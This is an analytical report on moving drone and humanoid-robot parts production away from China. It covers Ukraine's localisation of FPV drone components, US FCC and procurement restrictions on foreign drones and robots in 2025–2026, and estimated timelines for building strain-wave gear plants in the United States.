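Ukraine built several thousand FPV drones in 2022 and more than 200,000 a month in 2025, according to Savchii, Kostiuk and colleagues. Their study is a joint project of the Snake Island Institute, a Ukrainian defence research centre, and IRON, a group of arms makers. The number of companies making unmanned systems rose from several dozen to over 900. With enough orders, these companies could make up to 10 million drones a year.

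At first, nearly all the parts in Ukrainian drones were Chinese. Ukrainian companies began developing their own after China restricted exports in 2023 and 2024, according to The Public's *Ukraine has reached a new stage in drone production*. The Snake Island Institute describes prices tripling overnight and production lines stopping because they lacked parts that cost pennies.

The table shows Savchii and colleagues' estimates of the share of each part that Ukrainian companies were making by late 2025 and the share they could make within a year.

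| Part | Made in Ukraine | Possible within a year | Main imported inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airframes | 85% | 100% | carbon fibre |
| Control radios | 70% | 100% | chips, circuit boards |
| Analogue video transmitters | 55% | 100% | chips, circuit boards |
| Flight and speed controllers | 25% | 75% | chips, circuit boards |
| Thermal cameras | 14% | 90% | sensors, lenses |
| Motors | 12% | 50% | magnets, bearings |
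| Daylight cameras, digital video links | almost none | no figure | whole unit |
| Battery cells | none | no figure | whole cell |

These estimates rely on what manufacturers said about their own output and the size of the market. The forecasts are probably optimistic, since the manufacturers were asking for subsidies to expand. But it is plausible that Ukraine's share is lowest for the parts that need the most specialised equipment and materials.

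Most of the imported inputs come from China. The motor maker Motor-G says it has localised 80 per cent of its production, but it still can't buy small magnets and bearings in Ukraine, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine’s Motor-G Reached 80% Localization of Drone Motors*. Ukraine makes bearings, but mainly large ones. The 80 per cent refers only to Motor-G's production, while the 12 per cent in the table is the share of all drone motors that Ukrainian companies make.

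Thermal cameras, which let pilots see at night, have a similar problem. Ukrainian companies design them and write the software but import the infrared sensors and lenses. Europe makes about 600,000 of these sensors a year, while Ukraine needs 4 million, according to an executive at the camera maker Odd Systems cited in *The not-so-secret vulnerability in Ukraine’s drone arsenal?* (Kullab, 2026).

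New drone designs can also create new dependence on China. Some drones now trail a thin optical fibre that carries the pilot's commands, so the enemy can't jam them by radio. The Kyiv Independent found one manufacturer using fibre from China's Hubei province, bought through intermediaries. The manufacturer said nobody in Ukraine was trying to make the fibre yet.

### How much is still Chinese

The Chinese share of components fell from 100 per cent at the start of the war to about 38 per cent in 2025, according to Defence24. The 2025 figure comes from the Snake Island Institute and a Ukrainian trade association. It is hard to reconcile with the table unless many of the motors, controllers and cameras come from places like Taiwan and Europe.

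Customs data suggest an even steeper fall. Kullab reports that nearly 90 per cent of imported drone parts came directly from China in early 2024, but only 28 per cent did in the first eight months of 2026. However, many parts recorded as Polish or Czech very likely came from China. Chinese export controls had pushed Ukrainian buyers towards intermediaries in other countries, so part of the fall comes from Chinese parts arriving by a different route.

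Some individual companies have made rapid progress. Three years ago, Vyriy got nearly 90 per cent of its attack drones' components from China, and it now says that 70 to 80 per cent are Ukrainian. It had an advantage over most drone makers because it also makes flight controllers and radios. But only 5 per cent of the trade association's member firms said they used no Chinese components. Because so many cells, magnets and sensors still come from China, Ukraine may not have reached the half-value date even for the drones it assembles itself.

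### Why localisation was fast

The war gave parts makers a larger market than most start-ups could expect in peacetime. Ukraine's market for analogue video transmitters alone reaches about 150,000 units a month.

Parts makers could also get their products into use quickly, without the long qualification that carmakers require of suppliers. Ukrainian military workshops test alternative controllers and swap transmitters themselves, adapting every week to Russian jamming. If a new part fails, the army usually loses one cheap drone. Manufacturers can redesign a Ukrainian part within days, while a change can take months in a foreign supply chain.

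Having many small companies helped too. Small transmitter makers change frequencies faster than large ones, though they can't match Chinese volumes. Ukrainian companies also quickly learned to make some of the harder parts. RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine advances drone production without Chinese components* (2026) cites a New York Times report that most Ukrainian defence companies couldn't make the key circuit boards for small attack drones a year earlier.

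Government support for product development was modest. The main grant programme, Brave1, pays at most 8 million hryvnias (less than $200,000) per project. Tax and customs rules often favour imported components over Ukrainian ones.

Nearly all the parts makers that Savchii and colleagues interviewed said they could produce more but lacked orders. Ukrainian flight controllers cost up to 30 per cent more than Chinese ones at retail, and the gap is wider for bulk orders. Chinese suppliers can also deliver large quantities at once. Ukraine reportedly obtained an exemption from the European Union in August 2026 to keep buying Chinese drone parts, according to CNA's *Europe's race to arm Ukraine* (2026).

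### American restrictions since 2020

The United States began restricting Chinese drones before its own companies could replace them. DroneXL, a drone news site, estimates that DJI had 70 to 80 per cent of the American market before the communications regulator, the FCC, acted in December 2025.

The table draws on DroneXL; Morgan Lewis' *FCC Exempts Certain Drones and Components from Covered List* (2026); Inside Global Tech's *FCC Updates Covered List to Conditionally Approve the Use of Certain Drones* (2026); Shepardson's *US agency removes Chinese toy drones from import ban list* (2026); Edwards' *FCC Extends Drone Exceptions, Seeks Comment on Foreign Military-Grade Drone Ban* (2026); sUAS News' *Rupprecht Law* (2026); and a Thai-language report from RYT9 (2026).

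| Date | Measure |
|---|---|
| 2020 | A defence law bars the military from using certain foreign-made drones, and the Pentagon starts a list of approved models called Blue UAS |
| December 2024 | Congress orders a security audit of DJI, which no agency completes |
| December 2025 | The FCC puts all foreign-made drones and their critical components on its Covered List of security risks |
| January 2026 | It exempts Blue UAS models and products with enough American content |
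| March 2026 | It clears the first four individual products |
| June 2026 | It exempts simple toy drones |
| July 2026 | It extends the January exemptions to 2028 and proposes to stop imports of older models from nine companies |
| November 2026 | It exempts 71 companies that make drones, routers, robots or power inverters, in return for promises to invest $4.4 billion in moving production |

The December 2025 listing stops new models from getting the radio approval they need for sale, but shops can still sell models that already have it, and the FCC (2025) stressed that owners could keep flying their drones. American manufacturers therefore still have to compete with older DJI models.

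The listing covers motors, batteries, cameras and flight controllers, whereas the FCC's later entry for advanced robots doesn't mention parts. According to Steptoe's *FCC Adds Drones to the Covered List*, to count as American, a drone must be made in the United States and domestic components must account for more than 65 per cent of its cost, so up to about a third of the cost can be foreign.

### Skydio's batteries

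In October 2024 China imposed sanctions on Skydio, the best-known American drone maker, which had sold drones to Taiwan. The sanctions cut the company off from its only battery supplier, and DroneXL reports that Skydio was rationing batteries within weeks. The company told customers that it would supply one battery per drone and didn't expect new suppliers until the following spring. Skydio therefore expected to take about half a year to replace the supplier of one part, even though companies in South Korea and Taiwan also make battery cells.

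### Late deliveries to the Pentagon

The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, wants more than 200,000 cheap attack drones by 2027. It holds a competition about every six months and orders from the best performers. Officials designed the competitions partly to expose shortages of motors, batteries and radios, and to push manufacturers away from Chinese parts, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Drone Dominance Gauntlet Names 11 FPV Winners*.

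Component shortages slowed deliveries from the first competition. Its eleven winners were supposed to deliver half their drones within two and a half months and the rest within four and a half. *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* (Roblin, 2026) reports that after more than five months they had delivered 13,440 of the 22,320 drones listed on the official tracker, and only three companies had finished. One of the three is the American branch of a Ukrainian mass producer.

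Roblin infers from the delays that almost the whole industry was short of permitted motors, batteries, chips and speed controllers. Other problems may have contributed to the delays, but a parts shortage fits what officials expected. Neros, the first company to finish, had specialised in mass production early and got a bonus order for 2,000 more drones.

The second competition, in the summer of 2026, led to plans for about 60,000 more drones. Officials describe these drones as cheaper and more reliant on American suppliers (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*). The Pentagon has also conditionally backed the drone maker PDW's $820 million expansion of component production (TechRadar, *America pours $820 million into homegrown drone parts*).

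### Demand, rules and suppliers

DroneXL puts total American output at fewer than 100,000 drones a year. Ukraine makes more than that in two weeks, counting only FPVs.

American drones are also more expensive. The first Pentagon orders came to roughly $150 million for 30,000 drones, or about $5,000 each (IDGA's *Drone Dominance Program Explained*), and the target for later orders is about $3,000 each. Neros has sold the Marine Corps about 8,000 drones for $17 million, or about $2,125 each (Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet Phase 1*). A basic Ukrainian FPV is commonly quoted at around $500, though the American contracts may include control stations and other equipment.

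Ukraine took about three years to start making a large share of its simpler drone parts. The United States has for six years restricted military purchases of drones with Chinese parts, and it still lacks enough motors and batteries. But the drones it buys for its forces should contain far fewer Chinese parts than Ukraine's.

The American rules explain only part of the difference in output. An executive at TAF Industries, a large Ukrainian manufacturer, told Kullab that using only Western parts could raise costs by as much as 60 per cent and cut production by a similar amount. A 60 per cent cut would leave Ukraine making about 80,000 FPVs a month, still roughly ten times American output. The cut could be deeper if every Ukrainian company had to compete for the same few European sensors. Even so, most of the gap probably comes from Ukraine's enormous demand and the suppliers that emerged to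 meet it.

Most of the first American winners fell behind even though they had to supply only about 5,000 drones a month between them, a fortieth of Ukraine's output, so low demand doesn't explain the late deliveries. Ukrainian companies could keep using Chinese motors until a Ukrainian supplier made a good enough replacement, but an American company supplying the military has to wait for the scarcest permitted part, even if it has everything else. Robot makers would face the same problem if the government banned Chinese parts before other suppliers were ready.

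### Where robots differ

A drone's propeller sits directly on the motor shaft, so the drone needs no precision gearbox. Ukraine's experience is therefore useful for judging how quickly a country can learn to make motors and control boards, but not strain-wave gears or roller screws. These go into the actuators, the most expensive part of a humanoid. This helps explain why avoiding Chinese parts nearly triples the reported cost of an Optimus but adds at most about 60 per cent to that of a Ukrainian drone.

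Niko Ciminelli, an investor and adviser to SemiAnalysis, told Schneider that even with enormous investment now, the United States might close only a quarter of the gap in actuators within a decade. Ciminelli didn't explain the estimate. It looks too pessimistic for the motors, given what Ukraine has managed in a few years, but it could be right for the gears.

Robots also have to last much longer than drones. An attack drone's motors may run for less than an hour in total, while a factory robot's joints have to work for thousands of hours. Soldiers can test a new drone motor in an afternoon, but a robot maker needs much longer to find out whether a bearing will wear out in its second year.

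Robot makers also can't offer suppliers orders nearly as large as Ukraine's. At four motors per drone, Ukraine's FPVs use at least 800,000 motors a month, and 12 per cent of that is about 96,000. All the humanoids shipped by companies outside China in the first half of 2026 would have needed only about 5,600 motors a month for their bodies, even if each had as many actuators as Optimus.

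## American humanoid robots and the import restrictions of 2026

In 2026 the United States began restricting foreign robots much as it had restricted foreign drones. The robot rules are looser about parts than the drone rules, and they let Chinese companies keep selling models already on the American market. American makers therefore gained some protection from new competitors and kept access to Chinese components. A formula in procurement law determines how much access they have, and it could also shut out some robots assembled in the United States.

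### The measures from June to November

The Defense Department acted first, adding Unitree to its list of Chinese military companies in June. The listing mainly affects the department's own purchases. The department can't sign contracts with listed companies, and from June 2027 it can't buy their products through other suppliers either, although the law exempts components. Private companies and universities can still buy from Unitree.

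A much broader measure followed on 28 July, when the FCC added foreign-made mobile robots to its Covered List. As with drones, the FCC (2026) can no longer approve new foreign models for sale. Morgan Lewis' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026) explains that the listing covers robots that move on the ground, weigh more than 4.4 pounds (two kilograms) with any docking station, sense their surroundings, connect to a network and work at a distance from the person in charge. This includes humanoids, four-legged robots, and many warehouse vehicles and robot vacuum cleaners, but not fixed factory arms.

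The government justified the listing partly by citing past security failures. K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) describes a flaw found in early 2026 that gave outsiders access to the cameras and home maps of thousands of household robots, and an earlier one that let an attacker take over Unitree robots and search for others nearby. But the listing depends on where a robot comes from, not how secure it is. Constantin's *FCC bans foreign robots and inverters over China fears* (2026) points out that the order never mentions China. A robot built in Japan or Canada is on the list even if an American company designed it, according to Fenwick's *FCC Bans New Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters*.

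Models that already had approval can stay on sale. Caixin's *美国以安全为由管控人形机器人进口 FCC已注册型号可继续销售* (2026) reports that Unitree, AgiBot, Leju and at least two other Chinese makers had registered some of their established models. Three days after the listing, Unitree told investors that its main products were still authorised but that future models might not get into the United States (Ma 2026, *China's Unitree Robotics flags risks to future US sales under FCC restrictions*).

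The restriction should therefore have a greater effect as these models age. Their makers can update the software until at least January 2029 but can't freely change the hardware, and Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* warns that even minor modifications may need an approval that the FCC can no longer give. Unitree reduced the G1's overheating by changing its motors and adding fans. Today it might have to leave a similar improvement out of the American version. Because a two-year-old robot is already old in this field, the restriction could matter more than a ban on new models suggests.

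American researchers could lose access sooner. K&L Gates reports that a company can import up to 4,000 foreign robots for research and development without approval, and that the FCC has proposed cutting that limit to 40.

The listing doesn't affect purchases by the federal government, according to the FCC's fact sheet. A bipartisan bill in Congress, the American Security Robotics Act, would stop federal agencies from buying ground robots made by Chinese companies.

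The FCC has since begun to make exceptions. In October it gave Intel a one-year waiver for foreign-made robotic devices to avoid disruption (Reuters, *FCC grants Intel waiver for foreign-made robotic devices*, 2026). This is apparently the decision that the law firm Wiley's *Covered List Roundup* (2026) describes as the first to allow hardware changes to an already approved robot. In November the FCC exempted 71 companies, including robot makers.

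The third measure has changed nothing so far. On 28 October President Trump signed a proclamation under Section 232 of a 1962 trade law, which lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. The Commerce Department had been investigating imports of robots and industrial machinery since September 2025 and concluded that these imports pose such a threat. Trump ordered talks with trading partners instead of a tariff, with a 180-day deadline of 26 April 2027. If the talks fail, the options include tariffs, quotas, fees and a programme to encourage investment in American production, as Stan (2026) reports in *Robot imports ‘threaten to impair the national security’, Trump says*.

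Robots were the third import in about three months for which Trump chose talks after a national security investigation, after wind turbines and commercial aircraft, according to the Taiwanese site Yam News' *美國評估進口機器人威脅國安 川普暫不課關稅尋求協商* (2026). A robot tariff in 2027 is possible, but a company deciding today where to build a gear factory can't count on one.

### How the listing treats parts

Unlike the drone listing, the robot listing names no parts, so a company can still import a Chinese actuator or battery on its own. The origin of the parts matters in another way, which Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) explains. A robot counts as foreign unless it meets the Buy American standard, the same rule that exempts some drones, which requires American manufacture and more than 65 per cent American components by cost. The threshold rises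 to 75 per cent in 2029. (K&L Gates gives 70 per cent, but Sidley and two other law firms agree on 75.)

McKinsey's cost shares show how demanding this is. Suppose actuators account for 50 per cent of a robot's parts cost, sensors and computing for 15 per cent each, and the structure and battery for 10 per cent each. A company that made all its actuators in the United States and imported everything else would reach 50 per cent domestic content and fail. If it also made the structure and battery there, it would reach 70 per cent and pass, but only until 2029.

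Tesla would have more trouble. Actuators make up at least 40 per cent of the parts cost in McKinsey's range, so a robot with imported actuators can't get above 60 per cent American content. If Tesla assembled Optimus in Texas with actuators from its Chinese suppliers, Optimus would count as foreign. The suppliers' planned factories in Thailand wouldn't help, because the rule treats Thai parts the same as Chinese ones. Tesla would need an exemption, or suppliers with American plants.

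Parts from allied countries don't count towards the threshold either. Sidley notes that the Pentagon's own version of the Buy American rule gives credit for components from treaty partners, but the FCC adopted the version that doesn't. A strain-wave gear from Harmonic Drive's factory in Japan therefore counts as foreign, just like one from Leaderdrive, while a gear from Harmonic Drive's plant in Massachusetts could count as American. The listing encourages companies to move production to the United States but not to allied countries, even though most of the alternatives to Chinese precision parts come from Japan and Germany.

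The formula is much less strict about materials, because Buy American rules cover the origin of components that go directly into the finished product but generally not the origin of the parts inside them. An actuator made in Ohio should therefore count as American at its full cost, even if it contains a Chinese magnet and Japanese bearings. A robot could pass the test even if it would be impossible to build without magnets exported from China.

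Lawyers disagree about whether the 65 per cent test always applies. Morgan Lewis and Morrison Foerster note that procurement law generally waives it for commercial off-the-shelf products, which would leave only the requirement to manufacture in the United States. A company could then assemble a robot in Texas from Chinese parts and sell it freely. But K&L Gates cites FCC guidance that a robot qualifies only if it passes the test. The waiver also fits new models poorly, because an off-the-shelf product must already sell in substantial quantities, and a new robot can't be sold in the United States until the FCC approves it. The waiver would encourage companies to move only final assembly, which is the easy part, whereas the test would force them to move most of their components too.

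Companies that fail the test can apply to the Defense Department for a conditional approval until 1 January 2028. They have to submit a full list of parts and their countries of origin, explain why they don't build the robot in the United States, and give a dated plan for moving production there, including investment, hiring and floor space. They then report on their progress every quarter. Morrison Foerster thinks an applicant that relies heavily on China is very unlikely to succeed, whatever it promises to invest. Most of the companies that have won such approvals for other products are from the United States or allied countries, so an allied robot maker has a route to approval if it promises to move production to the United States.

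### What American companies make themselves

Most American humanoid makers assemble their robots in the United States or plan to, but they differ in how many of the parts they make themselves. The table lists the companies' plans.

| Company | American production | Announced capacity or goal |
|---|---|---|
| Figure | motors, hands, batteries and final assembly in California | 12,000 robots a year on its first line |
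| 1X | motors, hands, batteries and final assembly in Hayward, California | 10,000 in the factory's first year |
| Agility | final assembly in Salem, Oregon | 10,000 a year |
| Tesla | final assembly, with many actuators from Chinese suppliers | 1 million a year in Fremont, California |
| Apptronik | final assembly with the contract manufacturer Jabil | no figure |

Actual output is far below announced capacity. Figure, 1X and Agility alone have announced capacity for 32,000 robots a year, or 16,000 in six months. All the companies outside China together shipped at most about 1,200 humanoids in the first half of 2026, less than 8 per cent of that six-month capacity. The comparison is a little unfair, because the announced capacities are what the factories should eventually reach, and shipment counts may leave out robots that a company keeps for its own use. So far, American makers have shown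 that they can build hundreds of humanoids, but have only forecast that they can build tens of thousands.

Figure and 1X have moved the most work to the United States. They wind their own motors and assemble their own hands, so they do in their own factories much of what a Chinese tier 1 supplier does for Tesla. Parts made in-house can still contain a good deal of Chinese material. The motors need magnets, nearly all of which are made in China, and the battery packs need cells, which come mainly from Asia.

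Agility's factory and Apptronik's agreement with Jabil are for final assembly, which a company can set up within a year or two if the parts are available. Jabil offers mass-production experience that a young robot company lacks, but not a source of gears or magnets.

RoboStore, an American distributor of Unitree's robots, is now moving into manufacturing robots. It has reason to, since it can't sell Unitree's next models. A distributor knows its customers and how to repair what it sells, but it has to learn or buy nearly everything else it needs to make robots.

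### Can a company do without the supplier network?

The *New York Times* reported in June 2026 that building a robot without China was nearly impossible. *Forbes* replied that American companies don't need to copy China's network of suppliers if they make the parts themselves.

The first claim is too strong for parts but about right for materials. Most of the parts for an Optimus were already on sale outside China in 2025, at nearly three times the cost. But heavy rare earths still come almost entirely from China. A company that switched to magnets without them would have to redesign its motors and find a supplier for small batches, and its robot would cost far more than a Chinese one. "Nearly impossible" is a fair description only of doing all this at a competitive price today.

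*Forbes* has a good point about coordination. Samsung and TSMC could move more easily because they controlled so much of their own production. A robot company that makes its own actuators doesn't have to persuade a gear maker, a motor maker and an encoder maker to build three factories for a customer that orders a few hundred units. It can also change a motor and its gearbox in the same week, which helps while designs are still changing quickly.

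In-house production is less practical further down the supply chain. A robot maker can wind coils and cut simple gears, but it won't refine neodymium or make its own chips and ball bearings. In the hypothetical example at the start, moving both assembly and actuators shifted only 37 per cent of the value. A company that also cut its own gears would shift more, but it would need gear-cutting machines.

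A robot maker can't bring the production of machine tools in-house either. The United States imported $5.8 billion of the $11.4 billion of machine tools it used in 2025, according to *Who Builds the Machines That Build the Machines?* (Michelle Sun, 2026). American plants make many everyday machine tools, but Sun found no confirmed American volume producer of precision grinders, or of the machines that grind the small-toothed gears robot joints need. The United States depends mainly on Japan and Germany for these machines, as China does, so the dependence needn't stop a company that can order a German grinder and wait for it.

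The bigger weakness of in-house production is scale. A company that builds 1,000 robots a year with 28 actuators in each needs only 28,000 actuators, divided among several sizes. Leaderdrive claims capacity for more than a million gears a year and sells them to many customers. If every American robot maker produces actuators only for its own robots, none will get the low costs that come with high volume until its robot sells very well. Unitree also makes its own actuators, but it buys the materials and simpler parts from suppliers that had already grown large by serving the electric car and drone industries. In-house production lets an American company start without a supplier network, but the company would probably still need one to match Unitree's costs.

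### A quarter of the way in a decade

Niko Ciminelli has the most pessimistic of the three views, estimating that the United States might close only a quarter of the actuator gap in ten years, even with enormous investment. This estimate is also the hardest to test, because Ciminelli didn't say whether the gap is in output, cost or skill.

If it means output, Ciminelli could easily be right. Chinese companies shipped at least 30 times as many humanoids as everyone else in the first half of 2026, and their output is growing quickly. American production could increase a hundredfold in a decade and still be less than a quarter of China's.

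However, the United States doesn't have to match China's output to supply itself. Most of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 went to Chinese buyers. Even by the highest count, only about 6,000 were left for the rest of the world, including the United States. At 28 actuators each, those robots would need 168,000 actuators, a modest number for an industry with three or four committed companies. The American market will grow, and relocation depends on whether American factories can grow with it.

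If the gap is one of skill, the time needed to close it depends on the strain-wave gear. Leaderdrive's 14 years suggest that learning to make a good one from scratch could well take more than a decade. But Harmonic Drive already makes gears in Massachusetts, so the United States wouldn't be starting from scratch. An American company could also do without strain-wave gears, as Unitree did, if it could get enough magnets for the larger motors it would then need.

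The pessimism about cost seems the best founded, because none of the American plans comes close to the production volume over which Chinese suppliers spread their factory costs. The forecast of a quarter of the way by 2036 is plausible for American costs relative to Chinese ones, but much too pessimistic about how long the United States would have to go without actuators of its own.

### Who would pay for a robot tariff

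A tariff on imported robots would make them more expensive for American factories, which need automation to compete with countries where wages are lower. Manufacturers' associations have raised this objection, which is more serious because the Section 232 investigation covers far more than robots. According to ifeng's *特朗普认定进口威胁国家安全，却暂缓加税，为制造业成本留出缓冲* (2026), the investigation includes computer-controlled machining centres, grinders, presses, industrial furnaces and laser cutters. It also includes parts, as the title of the White House's *Adjusting Imports of Robotics, Industrial Machinery, and Their Parts and Components* (2026) indicates. Anyone who wanted to make gears or magnets in the United States would first have to buy some of this equipment, much of it from abroad.

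The damage would be moderate for a robot arm. Suppose an arm costs $50,000, and fitting it with tools, installing it and programming it costs another $100,000. A 25 per cent tariff on the arm adds $12,500, or about 8 per cent of the total. If the robot saves its owner $75,000 a year, it pays for itself in 26 months instead of 24. Some barely worthwhile projects would no longer be worth doing. Machine tools would be worse affected, because the machine itself accounts for more of the buyer's total cost. The same tariff adds $250,000 to the cost of a $1 million gear grinder.

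Switching to an American supplier would often be impossible at first, because American factories make few industrial robots. Fanuc, Yaskawa and Teradyne Robotics have announced investments in the United States. A general tariff would have little effect on China, because most American robotics imports come from Japan, Germany and South Korea.

Supporters of protection reply that dependence is the greater risk. Ash Sharma of the research firm Interact Analysis told reporters that the government now clearly regards reliance on imported robots as a national security problem. Brendan Schulman of Boston Dynamics, which makes four-legged and humanoid robots, welcomed the proclamation as a strong signal of support for a domestic supply chain. Bob Little, former head of robotics strategy at the components maker Novanta, was more worried about sensors, actuators and precision gears than about finished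 robots, and thought American manufacturers most needed help with those components.

*8 Experts Weigh In On The FCC Foreign Robot Ban* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that executives were also divided over the FCC's listing. Gavin Kenneally of Ghost Robotics, which competes with Unitree in four-legged robots, called spyware on Chinese robots "an active fact". Samuel Reeves of FORT Robotics thought the ban needlessly hurt allies. Brad Porter of Cobot called it a sensible first step but said "protection and leadership are different things".

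Koetsier also quotes two forecasts of the listing's effects. The research firm IDC expects it to reduce American humanoid sales by 41 per cent by 2027 and 58 per cent by 2030. OpenMind, which makes robot software, says prices could triple, from $50,000 to $150,000. That increase looks like a worst case, because avoiding Chinese parts entirely would roughly triple the cost, and the listing does not require this. Up to 35 per cent of the parts can be foreign, as can the materials inside the rest. IDC's forecast is more believable, because buyers who wanted a cheap new Chinese model may buy nothing.

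Protection makes more sense for humanoids than for factory arms. Few American factories depend on humanoids yet, nearly all the competition is Chinese, and the existing domestic industry could use the orders. Factory arms come mostly from allies, and thousands of American manufacturers rely on them. The FCC avoided most of the harm to those manufacturers by exempting fixed arms, but a broad Section 232 tariff would not avoid it.

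Japan and China both built their robot industries on large numbers of domestic buyers, whom Japan encouraged with tax breaks. A tariff gives American makers a larger share of their domestic market but also shrinks that market. The investment programme listed as an option in the proclamation would be closer to Japan's approach, particularly if some of the money went to robot buyers.

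## How long each step of moving a parts industry takes

The eight cases differ most in how long they took to get from the first unit to half of output. In the table, each move starts with the decision, approval or rule change that triggered it. Phones and industrial robots have two rows each because both cases include two moves.

| Move | Layer moved | Start | First unit | Half of output moved | What stayed behind |
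|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notebook computers, Taiwan to China | final assembly | November 2001 | 2001 | about 2003 | chips, disks, most design work |
| Robot arms, United States to Japan | whole robot | October 1968 | May 1969 | about 1988 | software and cameras |
| Robot arms, to China | whole robot | no clear date | before 2013 | 2024, by ownership | many precision gears and machine tools |
| Samsung phones, China to Vietnam | assembly, batteries, cameras | May 2008 | April 2009 | by the end of 2018 | many parts, most materials |
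| iPhones for the US market, China to India | final assembly | 2017 | 2017 | by June 2025 | most parts |
| Washing machines, Asia to the United States | assembly and large parts | February 2017 | January 2018 | about 2019 | motors and circuit boards |
| AI chips, Taiwan to the United States | wafer processing | May 2020 | late 2024 | not in current plans | packaging, memory, newest processes |
| Magnets, China to other countries | refining and magnet making | December 2021 (MP's Texas factory) | 2025 | after 2035 | heavy rare earths, equipment |
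| Drone parts, China to Ukraine | simple parts | 2023 | no date | by late 2025 | battery cells, magnets, sensors |
| Humanoids, to the United States | assembly, some actuators | March 2025 (Figure's factory) | by mid-2026 | not reached | magnets, battery cells, many precision parts |

The humanoid start date comes from The Body Problem, which also reports that Figure designed its factory to grow to 100,000 robots and three million actuators over four years.

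Kawasaki and Samsung each produced their first units in less than a year, while TSMC and MP, which had to set up much harder processes, took no more than about four and a half years. Moving half of output then took between two and twenty years. Final assembly reached that share in about two years when companies had a strong reason to hurry, as the makers of notebooks and washing machines did. In nearly every case, production of the hardest parts and materials did not move.

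The type of product only partly determines how long a move takes. The rest depends on what a company has to do before it can sell a part. Samsung took up to ten years to move phone assembly because for much of that time it wanted to keep its Chinese plants. Japanese robot makers had a working product within months but spent nearly two decades winning customers. Ukraine, where the war created demand, moved simple parts almost as fast as other countries moved assembly.

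### The steps in opening a parts plant

A company first needs a site and permits. Fanuc plans to finish a new building in Michigan about 20 months after announcing it, including the time to buy the land, according to *Fanuc America Announces $90 Million Investment for U.S. Robot Manufacturing* (2026). TSMC took 11 months to start building in Arizona, but few makers of robot parts will need permits as complicated as a chip factory's.

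Construction took an average of 18.4 months for American factory projects worth $10 million to $100 million and 27.7 months for larger ones, according to the Census Bureau's *Average Number of Months from Start to Completion for Private Nonresidential Construction*, which covers projects finished in 2024 and 2025. A company that finds a suitable empty building can avoid most of this construction time, as Samsung did in South Carolina.

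Machines can take as long to arrive as the building takes to construct. *Precision Machine Tools as a Potential Bottleneck for Humanoid Robotics*, by the investment blogger moodywriter13, gives a lead time of 12 to 24 months for the machines that grind precision gears, and a price of €1 million to €3 million each. The blogger doesn't give a source for either figure.

Harmonic Drive appears to have been quicker. In October 2021, it announced a plan to raise its Japanese capacity from 150,000 to 220,000 gears a month (*Notice Regarding Investment to Increase Production Capacity at Ariake Plant*, 2021). It would spend ¥6.5 billion on equipment between March and August 2022, so the expansion would take ten months from the announcement. The Body Problem reports that capacity reached 220,000 in 2022. But the company had finished the building in 2019, and it may have ordered the machines before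 the announcement. The six months of spending are a reasonable guide to how long installation takes for a company that has done it before.

New machine operators need about a year of on-the-job training, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. They can do much of it at an existing plant while the new one is under construction, as TSMC's American recruits did in Taiwan.

Qualification time is harder to estimate, and McKinsey gives no figure for strain-wave gears. Endurance tests keep it from being very short. If a customer wants proof that a gear will run for 8,000 hours, a test that runs day and night takes 11 months. Engineers can shorten the test by overloading the gear, if the customer accepts that overloading causes the same kind of wear as normal use.

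The last step is ramp-up, which TSMC's chief executive says takes one to two years for a chip factory. A gear plant might ramp up somewhat faster.

Several of these steps can run at the same time. A company can order machines and start training people on the day it decides to build. Installation has to wait for both the building and the machines, qualification has to wait for a working line, and most customers won't buy in volume until they have approved it. The total time is therefore the longest of the parallel steps plus all the later ones:

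total = max(permits + construction, machine delivery, training) + installation + qualification + ramp-up

### An illustration: strain-wave gears made in the United States

Suppose an established maker decides to add capacity for 70,000 gears a month in the United States, as much as Harmonic Drive added in Japan. That would be 840,000 gears a year, enough for 30,000 robots with 28 of these gears each. Those robots would account for nearly all the annual capacity that Figure, 1X and Agility have announced combined.

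The plant would need lathes to shape the part, machines to cut its teeth and profile grinders to finish them. EMAG, a German company that sells all three, lists these steps for making the flexspline, the gear's thin steel cup.

The table is an illustration, not a forecast, and its allowances for permits and qualification are assumptions. In the quick case, the maker has an empty building, gets its machines in a year and sells to customers who already use the same gear from its Japanese plant. In the slower case, it builds on a new site and its customers insist on a full endurance test.

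| Step | When it can begin | Quick case | New site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permits | at once | none | 6 months |
| Construction | after permits | none | 18 months |
| Machine delivery | at once | 12 months | 24 months |
| Operator training | at once | 12 months | 12 months |
| Installation | when building and machines are ready | 6 months | 6 months |
| Qualification | when the line works | 6 months | 12 months |
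| Ramp-up | after approval | 12 months | 12 months |
| **Time to full volume** | | **36 months** | **54 months** |

The new site would take max(6 + 18, 24, 12) + 6 + 12 + 12 = 54 months, or four and a half years. The building and the machines are ready in the same month, so speeding up only one of them would not shorten the total. Each month saved in qualification or ramp-up would shorten it by a month.

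Actual factory projects have similar timelines. Nabtesco's *New plant for production of precision gears* (2022) announced the company's third manufacturing site, in Hamamatsu, Japan, which would double its capacity to two million gearboxes a year by 2026, about four years later. MP's first magnet factory also took about four years to start production.

A company that had never made the gear would need much longer. Leaderdrive took about 14 years to become a major supplier, though that includes the time it spent winning customers. The United States has a head start because Harmonic Drive opened a purpose-built plant in Beverly, Massachusetts, in January 2020. Robotics Business Review reports that the company expected the plant to increase its manufacturing capacity by several hundred per cent. If the plant still has empty space, the quick case is more realistic.

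### When the suppliers need new plants too

In the illustration so far, the gear maker can buy steel, bearings and grinders from existing suppliers, some of them abroad. Suppose instead that it has to wait for new American plants to make them, and that all the companies start on the same day.

A grinder maker would need 24 months for permits and construction, 6 to install its own machines and perhaps 12 to build and prove its first grinders, so it would deliver them in month 42. A bearing maker that imported its grinders would have approved bearings by month 42. A steel plant would take about ten months longer to build because it would cost more than $100 million, so its steel would be approved in month 52.

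| New American plants needed | Gears at full volume |
|---|---|
| None | month 54 |
| Bearings | month 66 |
| Grinders | month 72 |
| Steel | month 76 |
| All three | month 84 |

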